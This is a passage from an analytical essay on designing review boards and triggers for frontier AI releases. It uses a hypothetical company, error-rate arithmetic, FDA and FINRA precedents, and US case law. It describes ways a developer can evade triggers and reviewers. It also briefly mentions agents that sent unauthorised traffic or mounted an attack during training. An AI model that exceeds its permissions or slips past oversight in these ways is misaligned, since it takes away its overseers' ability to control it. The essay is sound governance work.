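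Part of the remedy is to let reviewers talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the theory. It identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity outperforms every other rule. A reviewer at Tillbrook who sees a warning sign should be able to show it to the others before the vote. If the panel splits, the rule could require more tests of the model, so that a single veto no longer settles the matter.

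### How the company responds to being reviewed

Sah and Stiglitz treat each person's error rates as fixed. In practice, a chief executive who knows that a board will check her decision may check less carefully herself. Even if the company in the example stopped checking and passed all 5 bad models, the independent reviewer would let through only 1.0, fewer than the 1.5 that the company would release alone. But if the reviewer that relies on the company's evidence keeps passing 70% of the bad models it sees, the company's own pass rate for bad models only has to rise from 30% to just above 43% before more of them are released with review than without it.

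Review also affects how much testing a company does. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and profits from approval whether or not its product is good. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see the evidence as it gradually arrives, and at any moment the company can continue its research, apply for approval or give up. The paper's main application is drug approval.

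Suppose first that the company can apply only once and the evaluator must answer yes or no. The company then does just enough research to get a yes. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, it applies as soon as the risk has fallen to 1%. If research were free and instant, all 95 good models in the example would be approved, along with an average of about 0.96 of the 5 bad ones. The good models would bring a benefit of 95 and the bad ones a loss of about 95. Although every approved release would meet the break-even test, the people the evaluator protects would be no better off than under a ban.

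An evaluator that can ask for more evidence sets a higher standard, partly because the company pays for the research. The company then gives up sooner on products with discouraging early results, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the evaluator commits in advance to a slightly lower standard than it would later be tempted to demand. Before testing starts, Tillbrook's board should announce what evidence will be enough, and then keep to it.

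They also find that when research is expensive enough, society does better if the company has the single take-it-or-leave-it application than if the evaluator sets the standard. The ranking reverses when research is cheap and delay does little harm. The result also counts the company's profit as part of society's gain and depends on the evaluator seeing honest results. These limits matter because a frontier developer might quote the finding against any strict gate.

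Companies can also choose which results to show, without falsifying any. Suppose a bad model has a 20% chance of passing a test each time, and the company runs the test three times and submits only the best result. The chance that it has a pass to submit is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, by the same formula as for polyarchy. Henry and Ottaviani note that their results still hold if the company sees the evidence privately, provided that it can prove what it discloses and the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. An evaluator who knows that a company tested for three months can infer that results are missing from a report that covers only one. Tillbrook's board should therefore receive a log of every test run, including abandoned ones, from a system that the release team cannot edit.

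A reviewer can also make different kinds of mistakes with different companies. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator that can veto a submission from a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. When the period of experiments is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large firms, which can experiment cheaply, and wrongful rejections fall mainly on small ones. When the period is long, the pattern reverses. A reviewer's record with the largest AI developers may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat a start-up.

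Finally, companies may choose not to submit their riskiest models. If expecting a review leads them to abandon 2 of the 5 bad models, the number the reviewer stops falls from 1.2 to 0.72, and the number released falls from 0.3 to 0.18. The reviewer would appear to be doing less even though the public was safer. The same thing may have happened under the 2016 chemicals law, where companies withdrew far more notices than the EPA prohibited or held. Some of the withdrawn chemicals may have been safe, but we can't tell how many from the number of withdrawals.

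### The missing measurements

For AI releases, there seem to be no published measurements of the inputs that these calculations need:

- the share of proposed releases that are bad;
- how often companies pass good and bad models;
- how often a reviewer passes the bad models that a company has missed;
- how far reviewers' errors overlap;
- what a bad release costs compared with what a good one brings; and
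- how much companies change their testing and submissions because of review.

Changing the first of these, the share of proposed releases that are bad, can by itself reverse the answer. If 1 in 100 is bad instead of 5, adding the independent reviewer is worthwhile only when the harm from a bad release is more than 39 times the benefit of a good one. If 20 in 100 are bad, the harm has to be only about 1.6 times the benefit.

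A company can't learn these error rates quickly from experience. With the rates in the example and ten proposed releases a year, it would wrongly release a bad model about once in seven years without the independent reviewer and about once in 33 years with one. A decade without an accident would therefore be little evidence of whether the reviewer was any good. Wrongful blocks are even harder to count, because no one finds out whether an unreleased model would have done harm.

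Tillbrook can measure some of this by training test models with known faults, mixing them with sound ones and recording which models its own staff and each reviewer pass. This would show how often each of them passes a faulty model or rejects a sound one, and how often the reviewers miss the same faults. Reviewers should not be able to tell a test from a real case, and the results would still be too favourable if real faults are harder to find than the planted ones.

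## Choosing which decisions are reviewed

In the calculations above, the independent reviewer examined nearly 92 models to stop 1.2 bad ones. Tillbrook could avoid most of that work by using a trigger, which is a fact or request that brings a decision before the review body. The reviewer would then examine only some of the models, but she couldn't stop a bad one that never reached her.

### What a trigger does to the figures

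Suppose a trigger refers 80% of the bad models that the company has passed and 20% of the good ones. If the reviewer's error rates are the same as before, she stops 0.96 bad models and blocks 1.8 good ones. She therefore blocks 1.9 good models for each bad one she stops, down from 7.5 when she examined everything. If the trigger refers only 30% of the bad models and still 20% of the good ones, she stops 0.36 bad models and the ratio rises to 5.0.

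The table adds two more arrangements. The last column again uses a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99 and leaves out the cost of review.

| Models sent to review | Examined | Bad stopped | Good blocked | Ratio | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 91.8 | 1.20 | 9.0 | 7.5 | +52 |
| 80% of bad, 20% of good | 19.3 | 0.96 | 1.8 | 1.9 | +35 |
| 30% of bad, 20% of good | 18.5 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 5.0 | −24 |
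| 20% of all, drawn by lot | 18.4 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 7.5 | −36 |
| Either of two independent 80%/20% triggers | 33.9 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 2.8 | +53 |

The 80% trigger has the best ratio, but reviewing every model has a higher net value if a bad release does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good. Reviewing the remaining models would stop another 0.24 bad ones and block another 7.2 good ones, or about 30 good models for each bad one. Tillbrook should not review them if a bad release does only 20 times as much harm as a good one does good.

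The 30% trigger is only a little better than a lottery. Even with a reviewer who never made a mistake, 1.05 bad models would be deployed without review, and the result would still be a net loss of about 14.

Two triggers can do much better than one. If each refers 80% of the bad models, their errors are independent, and either is enough to start a review, together they refer 96%. This is as good as reviewing everything, for a little over a third of the work. But if a model must set off both triggers, they refer only 64% of the bad ones. Rules can easily end up requiring both, for example when a company tests a model's abilities only if its training passed a certain size.

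### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it misses | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the amount of calculation that training takes) | Dangerous models that needed little of it | Stay just below the limit and improve the model later |
| Measured capability | Abilities that the tests did not bring out | Test without tools or with poor prompts |
| Company revenue | Dangerous models from small companies | Move the model into a separate company |
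| Substantial change to a released model | New uses of an unchanged model | Split the change into small updates |
| Incident | The first harm, and any harm nobody noticed | Record it as a routine fault |
| Request by a dissenting employee or outside evaluator | Problems that only the release team can see | Restrict access or punish people who object |

Legislators have mostly chosen compute, measured in floating-point operations (single calculations such as multiplying two numbers). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, uses 10²⁶, as did California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, grants that compute is easy to measure and that a company knows the figure before training starts, but she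 regards it as a screen rather than a definition of risk.

One reason is that training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in four years by one that takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Another is that a model can gain abilities after its main training. De Mooy mentions fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers. A rule can add the compute for later training to the total, but this won't capture gains from a better prompt or a new tool.

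Measuring capability directly gives a better indication of danger, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on context, prompting, the tools it can use and the systems around it. A model that fails a hacking test with no tools might pass with a code editor and an internet connection. The review board should therefore specify the test conditions, and someone outside the release team should run the tests.

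De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review. They can't do that if the threshold is classified, as it is in the current United States reviews. She points to export controls, where the government published limits on encryption and computer hardware but kept its assessment methods secret. However, companies can stop just short of a published limit, which is a good reason to use a second trigger alongside it.

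A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares start-ups the cost of a review, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A company with ten employees and no sales could publish a dangerous model's weights for free. Revenue is more useful for deciding who should pay for a review.

A trigger based on substantial change can cover abilities gained after release if it compares each update with the last version that the board reviewed. Suppose the rule instead compares each update with the version just before it and requires review when a test score rises by 10% or more. If Tillbrook makes three updates that each raise the score by 4%, the total gain is 12.5%, but none of the updates triggers a review. The rule should also count new tools and permissions as changes.

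A review triggered by an incident comes too late to prevent the first harm, and sometimes starts even later. At OpenAI, such a review would probably have been delayed by two months, because engineers took that long to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic. Incident-triggered reviews are still useful for deciding whether to keep a hosted model in service, but they are nearly useless for published weights.

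Requests from employees or evaluators can raise a danger that no threshold covers. They depend on people who know about the problem and are willing to report it, so they should go straight to the board and not through a manager. The company can still frustrate a request by withholding the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives an example from social media. The centre settles disputes between users and platforms under European Union law, and in the year to September 2026 it asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content needed for its reviews and received two. Tillbrook's board should treat missing records as insufficient information and hold the model until the records arrive.

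### Compulsory review and self-chosen cases

Every trigger described so far makes review compulsory. A review body can instead choose cases from the requests it receives, as the United States Supreme Court does for nearly all of its work. Under its rule of four, the Court hears a case if four of the nine justices vote to take it, although deciding the case normally takes five, so a minority can make the whole Court consider a question. In the 2024 term, the Court received 3,856 cases and heard argument in 73, just under 2%, according to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025).

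When the Court refuses a case, the lower court's decision stands for the people involved. The refusal sets no precedent and doesn't mean the justices agree with the decision. They may think the question is unimportant, or prefer to wait for a case with clearer facts.

Tillbrook could borrow the idea of letting a minority call for review. Suppose each of five board members independently flags half of the bad models and a tenth of the good ones. If the board requires two flags, it reviews 81% of the bad models and 8% of the good ones. If it requires three, a majority, it reviews 50% of the bad models and about 1% of the good ones.

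Meta's Oversight Board is far more selective than the Supreme Court. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight referrals from Meta, and 65 decisions. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained that under the early bylaws a rotating committee of members chose the cases by majority vote. The Board had to accept Meta's urgent referrals but could refuse its ordinary ones.

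The Oversight Board's refusal to hear a case is even weaker evidence that the original decision was right. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) favour cases that could set a precedent, matter to public debate and affect many people, and a mix of cases that covers a range of regions and languages. A plainly mistaken removal that affects one person may meet none of these criteria. Because the Board selects cases this way, the share of decisions it overturns doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong.

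Selecting a case can lead Meta to change its decision before the Board rules on it. Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects the case. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* (2023) reported that Meta had by then reversed itself about 80 times after a committee shortlisted cases. These reversals helped the users concerned and suggest that Meta would have overturned many of the original decisions if it had reviewed them again itself. If Tillbrook withdraws a release as soon as its board takes an interest, the board should still record why.

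The Board makes so few decisions that it depends on its general recommendations to reach everyone else. It had made 317 recommendations by August 2025, and it reports that Meta has carried out, is working on or says it already follows 74% of them. Published information confirms that Meta has fully or partly carried out 107, about a third.

Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes based on eligibility, not importance. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how hard such a caseload is to predict. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. In the year to September 2026 it received 43,000 disputes of all kinds, and it has more than doubled its review team in recent months. Where it could examine the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time. This isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people mostly dispute decisions they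 think are wrong. The centre's decisions are not binding, and it can't tell how often platforms carry them out.

Letting a review body choose its own cases makes sense when there are too many decisions to review and one ruling can settle many similar ones. Tillbrook proposes only about ten releases a year, each with different risks, so its board can review all of them, and it should certainly review every publication of weights. Letting the board choose its cases also works badly with a rule of "no release until cleared", because any model it declined to examine could not be released. If the company instead treats a model as cleared when the board declines to examine it, the company should not tell customers that the board has reviewed the model.

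### Decisions that never reach the reviewer

The rule that triggers review can exclude a whole class of decisions without anyone noticing. Facebook (2020) announced that the Oversight Board would at first handle only posts that the company had taken down. The Board could therefore correct wrongful removals but not decisions to leave harmful posts up. Similarly, a release board that heard only companies' appeals against holds would never learn about wrongful releases.

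Meta's Oversight Board reviewed no account bans for about five years. Meta chose the first such case as part of a pilot. According to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*, Meta had banned an Instagram account with 70,000 followers after threatening posts about a journalist. The Board, which received more than 750 public comments, agreed with the ban but criticised the process behind account bans. Users still had no official way to appeal a ban to the Board when Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reported on the plans. Little can be inferred about the bans that users complain of from one case that Meta picked and in which the Board agreed with its decision.

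### Reviewing relaxed oversight

A gate on public release has the same kind of gap. Suppose Tillbrook lets its server agent install updates without a technician approving each one. The company has released nothing and the model has not changed, so a trigger based on compute, capability or release would not apply. De Mooy argues that current laws and policies attach duties to individual models, while risk increasingly depends on which tools and data agents can reach, how permissions pass between them and how failures spread. Her article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in training and evaluations, which a gate on public release would not have covered either.

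Permissions can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent can leak customer records only if it can both read them and send data out, for example by email. If two managers each grant one of these permissions, neither has approved the combination. A request for a new permission should therefore list everything the agent can already do.

Tillbrook may make hundreds of these decisions a year, so here the board does need to choose among them. It could make review compulsory when a permission would let an agent:

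- take an action that the company cannot undo;
- reach systems outside the company; or
- give permissions to other agents.

The board could then pick cases from the rest, including a few at random. Each permission should expire after, say, 90 days, so that someone has to request it again and the board has another chance to review it.

Oversight can weaken even when nobody decides to relax it. If the agent proposes 200 changes in an eight-hour day, the technician has more than two minutes for each. If it proposes 2,000, she has about 14 seconds, and she will probably start approving them unread. The written rule still requires her approval, so a review triggered only by a decision to relax oversight will never happen. Tillbrook should measure how long approvals take and how often technicians refuse, and send the arrangement to the board for review when either figure falls sharply. It can also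 insert a few faulty changes to see whether anyone stops them.

### Tests for a poor trigger

Tillbrook can look for a poor trigger before a bad model gets past it:

- Apply the trigger to past incidents, including other companies' incidents. If it would have missed most of them, it needs replacing.
- Compare the share of bad models it refers with the share of good ones. If the two are close, a lottery would do nearly as well.
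- Plant faulty models. Out of 20, the stronger trigger in the example would refer about 16 and the weaker one about 6. Checking real models that skipped review would take far longer, because only about 0.4% of them would be bad under the stronger trigger and 1.4% under the weaker.
- Ask an engineer to get a planted model released without setting off the trigger, and to write down how she did it.
- Look for results just below the limit. If five models in a row score 9 on a test where 10 requires review, someone should find out why.
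- Find out who has to report the fact that starts a review. If only the release team knows it, the team can prevent the review by saying nothing.
- List the kinds of decision that have never come before the board. For each one, check whether the company has made no such decisions or whether the trigger leaves them out.

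## Choosing the reviewers and securing their independence

Even if a trigger sends the right models to Tillbrook's board, the board can still fail if its members don't understand the evidence or fear losing their seats. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces when it creates such a body. They conclude that most of a board's value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission. They argue from a few examples and don't measure whether one arrangement works better than another.

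### Appointment, term and removal

The company's directors can choose the first members, as they did at Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras. Meta instead set up a separate committee to choose the first members of its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee because choosing well takes time and expertise. Google shut down its external council a week after announcing it in 2019, partly because employees had petitioned against two members.

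Once the board exists, it can fill its own vacancies, so the company can't gradually change the board's direction through new appointments. But members may keep choosing people who think like them. Meta's Oversight Board reduces this risk by letting the public and Meta's directors suggest candidates, while a committee of the Board selects new members.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve for three years and can be reappointed twice. A short renewable term makes it easy to drop a weak member, but anyone who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A long, non-renewable term removes that reason. If Tillbrook gave its five members non-renewable five-year terms, with one ending each year, even a chief executive who controlled every appointment would need three years to replace a majority. But Tillbrook would also have to keep a bad choice for up to five years.

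Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how the member decided a case. Tillbrook also needs a rule about abolishing the board, since a company that can't remove one member may still be able to remove them all by abolishing it. Managers can disband an internal committee at any time, but an outside body with its own legal existence and a contract is harder to abolish.

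Members can also leave in protest. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned in 2022 after the company announced, without consulting them, plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. The resignations drew attention to the plan but effectively ended the board. Axon then created a new council that comments on a limited number of products.

### Pay, time and conflicts of interest

Axon's board held two official meetings a year. Members received $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and travel expenses. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work.

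Suppose a member of Tillbrook's board needs 80 hours to examine a release properly. Ten releases a year would take 800 hours, or about 17 hours a week for 48 weeks. A member who attends only two meetings a year would have to rely on the chief executive's summary. Members who do the full work need a real salary, and the risk of losing it could influence their decisions, so Tillbrook should fix each member's pay for the whole term.

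The company should also give up control of the board's funding. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a trust, which finances a separate company that contracts with the Oversight Board's members. The annual budget was $20 million when Schuett and colleagues wrote. They prefer this kind of indirect funding because a company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage.

Many people who understand frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. Excluding all of them would leave Tillbrook with few candidates. It could instead require members to sell their shares, or to disclose them and stand aside from affected cases. The rule should also cover shares in competitors, because a member who owns those might profit if the body wrongly blocks a deployment.

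When reviewers stand aside because of conflicts of interest, they can unintentionally make it easier for the company to release the model. If a hold needs three votes out of five and two members stand aside, the other three must all vote for it. Tillbrook can avoid this by appointing substitutes in advance.

### Expertise, staff and access

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also want members from varied backgrounds, who are more likely to notice an unfamiliar risk and less likely to share blind spots. Senior members can more easily get information and influence decisions, which matters most if the board can only advise, but junior people often do the actual work.

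The board therefore needs staff. An outside group, the Policing Project, did research and drafted reports for Axon's board. Tillbrook's board would need engineers who can run tests themselves. It should hire them directly, because an engineer on loan from the release team would eventually return to the managers whose product she had delayed.

An internal board can learn what is going on more easily than an outside one, which depends on public information and what the company shares. Companies can withhold results, send them late or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues suggest combining several sources, since managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective.

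Besides the test logs, Tillbrook's board needs access to the model itself, including a version without its filters, and to the people who ran the tests. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require private verifiers to describe in their reports any material limit on the access they received. A company board could adopt this useful practice now, at almost no cost.

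### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Shareholders or existing directors | The company | Can question managers and see internal records | They are responsible for the company's success |
| Government agency | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Can bind every company | Political pressure and a shortage of technical staff |
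| Private standards body under government supervision | Its own governing board, under rules the government approves | The industry | Can hire at industry salaries | Depends on the companies it reviews |
| Licensed private verifiers | The company, from a list the government approves | The company | Can specialise and try different methods | They compete for the company's business |

Directors already oversee the chief executive, so they seem the natural choice, but many work part-time and get their information from management. Whether they can stop the chief executive depends on the powers the company gives them.

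An agency doesn't need to win clients, and it can compare models from different companies. But its staff may leave faster than it can replace them, as happened at the EPA's chemicals office.

Licensed verifiers can be a weaker check when companies choose their own. Suppose there are five verifiers, each of which would independently pass 20% of bad models. If a company with a bad model can sound out all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The government can prevent this by assigning verifiers at random. It could also let companies choose but require them to disclose every verifier they approached.

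### Hassabis's proposal for an industry body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Most firms that trade securities with the public must belong to FINRA. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

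A similar body for AI could pay engineers enough to compete with AI laboratories and update its tests without waiting for Congress. The government would keep final authority through the supervising agency.

A review body funded by the companies it oversees may be reluctant to rule against them. FINRA is funded largely by the industry it regulates, but it has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually risk offending one. An AI review body might have only a handful of large members. If six companies paid equal shares, each would supply about 17% of the budget, and a threat to stop paying would be serious. A compulsory levy, set by law and collected by the government, would remove most of that leverage.

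Inspectors would need access to unreleased models and test results from competing companies. Those companies have good reason to worry about leaks, especially if inspectors come from a rival or later join one. But if each company can decide what to show, the review body will learn least about the models that most need inspection. A workable review body would need a legal right of access, strict security and a waiting period before inspectors could join a company they had inspected.

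### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, would create a market of private verifiers, which it calls independent verification organizations. It had not become law as of early October 2026.

The duty to hire a verifier would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. It would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad one.

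An Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods and its staff's qualifications. Its subcontractors would face the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if:

- the verifier's plan was materially misleading;
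- the verifier departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work;
- a change in its circumstances compromised its independence;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it failed to meet its other duties under the verification rules; or
- models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

Under an exception to the last ground, the verifier keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This could encourage verifiers to list every weakness they can think of to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings harder to find. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings.

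The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Insurance might otherwise be too expensive for a small verifier, but the protection means a careless verifier could lose its business without having to compensate the people its mistake had harmed.

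Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would still choose and pay its own verifier. For the separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the Act would bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar payment that depends on the result. It leaves most of the corresponding rules for verifiers to later regulations. Those regulations should set a minimum term for verifiers and stop a company from replacing one after a bad report, because the Act's verification section does neither. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers are and whether there are enough of them.

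The verifiers could recommend changes and refer violations to the authorities, but they would have no veto. They would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Embedded evaluators

Companies can also admit outside evaluators voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who have the same access as employees. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. The promises were only weeks old in early October, so it was too soon to know what would happen if an evaluator objected to an important release.

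Employee-level access would solve much of the information problem, since an evaluator could see failed tests and talk to the engineers who ran them. But an evaluator whom the company can dismiss has less security than a member of Meta's Oversight Board. Anyone judging these arrangements should find out who selects and pays the evaluators, who can end their access, and whether they can publish findings without the company's approval. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its assumptions, which is a reason to rotate them.

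Tillbrook could make its evaluators more independent by letting only the review board end their access.

### How often the drug regulator follows its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside specialists to vote on a product before the agency decides, but the vote isn't binding. This practice offers some evidence of what independent experts achieve without a veto.

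Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied FDA advisory committees' recommendations on medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from 22% of them. It was more restrictive than the committee in about three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest.

Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found a different pattern. The FDA approved drugs after 97% of the votes in favour but refused them after only 67% of the votes against, so on these figures it was much more likely to overrule a negative vote than a positive one. The two studies cover different products and years. A drug can also fail at first and win approval later, so the result may depend partly on when the researchers stop counting.

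Neither study shows how much influence the committees had. The FDA chooses which products go to a committee and writes the questions, and its staff may already agree with the experts before the vote. Still, a public vote makes it harder to ignore an objection quietly. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although no member of its committee had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Three members resigned, and the decision became a public controversy. An AI company with an advisory board should publish the board's votes and the company's reasons for any decision that departs from them.

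### Private vetoes after *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

American law restricts who can hold a compulsory veto. A private body may help a federal agency carry out the law, but Congress generally can't let that body use government power without supervision.

FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the expulsion. The court reasoned, in a passage quoted by National Law Review, that federal law generally turns expulsion into a ban on trading securities, so FINRA would be imposing that ban "without governmental superintendence or control". The court held only that Alpine was likely to win on this point and did not finally decide any of its constitutional claims.

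The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The trial judge has since dismissed Alpine's whole complaint, as AltsWire reports in *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts and found that she had no jurisdiction over the last. She held that FINRA is a private entity and rejected the argument that the President must appoint its officers. Other challenges continue. *FINRA Under Fire*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a March 2026 decision by another federal appeals court as a procedural win for FINRA that also contained a warning.

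For an AI review body modeled on FINRA, the safest course is to have a government agency review any compulsory hold before it takes effect. If that would take too long, the private body could recommend the hold and the agency could issue it. The FRONTIER Act similarly leaves binding orders to the government.

The problem arises when the law requires compliance with a private reviewer's refusal. Tillbrook could still agree by contract to obey an outside reviewer. If it broke the agreement, it might owe damages, but the reviewer would not be using government power.

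### Removing government reviewers after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For decades Congress tried to protect the members of some agencies by allowing the President to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He gave none of the reasons the law required and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to challenge her dismissal.

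On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by six votes to three that the protection was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use that power for him. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for FTC members.

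The decision directly concerned only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that those protections now appear legally precarious. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because of the bank's distinct history, but a new AI agency could hardly claim a similar one.

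A federal commission that could block a company's release would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the President could dismiss a member over a vote. The President might not have that power over a commission that only gave advice. The Court accepted that some offices Congress creates may not carry executive power, but it did not define the boundary.

Under *Alpine*, a private body with a compulsory veto needs a government agency to supervise it, and under *Slaughter*, the President can probably dismiss the people who run that agency. Congress can give the private reviewers secure jobs, but it can't easily do the same for the officials who may overrule them.

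Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority. On a five-member commission with three members from the President's party, a four-vote rule would require support from at least one member of the other party. The minority can stop a release if the commission needs four votes to clear a model, but the President's party can prevent a hold if the commission needs four votes to impose one.

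A President could also dismiss the two minority members and leave their seats empty. With a quorum of four, the remaining three could not act, and the default would apply in every case. If Congress fears that a President will push unsafe models through, it should combine the quorum with a clearance rule. But a President could also use that combination to keep AI companies from releasing anything.

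## Giving the review body power inside an AI company

Even well-informed reviewers with secure jobs can't stop a release unless the company gives them the power to. The table ranks six powers Tillbrook could give its board, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the board can do | Who can defeat it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend against a release | The chief executive, by ignoring it |
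| Written reasons | Make the chief executive answer its objection in writing | The chief executive, by giving a vague answer |
| Delay | Hold a release for a fixed time | The chief executive, by waiting |
| Conditions | Allow a release only with stated limits | The release team, by meeting them on launch day and dropping them later |
| Veto subject to override | Stop a release unless a named person or body overrules it | Whoever holds the override, by using it routinely |
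| Final veto | Stop a release with no appeal | The directors, by changing the rule, or anyone able to release the model without asking |

The ranking is rough, since a delay with no end is a veto, and so is a condition that nobody can meet.

A right to written reasons places little burden on the chief executive, but it stops her from ignoring an objection in silence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write a record of each decision before acting on it. The record would show who challenged the decision and whether the decider accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. If the chief executive overrode a warning, the record would name her. They warn that some companies will log an objection after acting, when it can no longer change anything. Tillbrook's board should therefore receive the written reasons while it can still reply.

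In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Tillbrook could do the same. If its chief executive wrote that her flaw-finding model was safe as long as nobody could get around its filters, the board could reopen the decision when somebody did.

Conditions rank above delay because they change what the company releases. For example, the board could limit the flaw-finding model to 50 vetted partners until the board itself lifts the limit.

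An override meant to correct an overcautious board has to be very accurate to do more good than harm. In the earlier example, an independent reviewer stopped 1.2 bad models and 9.0 good ones. Suppose the chief executive can override these holds and correctly releases 90% of the good models, a gain of about 8.1. Each bad model she releases causes a loss of 99, so her overrides do more harm than good if she releases more than about 7% of the bad ones. She is unlikely to do that well, because she has already approved all the bad models once. Tillbrook should give the override to someone else, such as two-thirds of the directors, and require them to publish their reasons.

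### Who can stop a release at four companies

The next table shows how four companies' published policies divide these powers. Anthropic's row describes its 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | Board of directors |
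| Anthropic | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, by refusing to approve | Board of directors |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | The same body | Not stated |
| Amazon | The team that tests the model | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Not stated |

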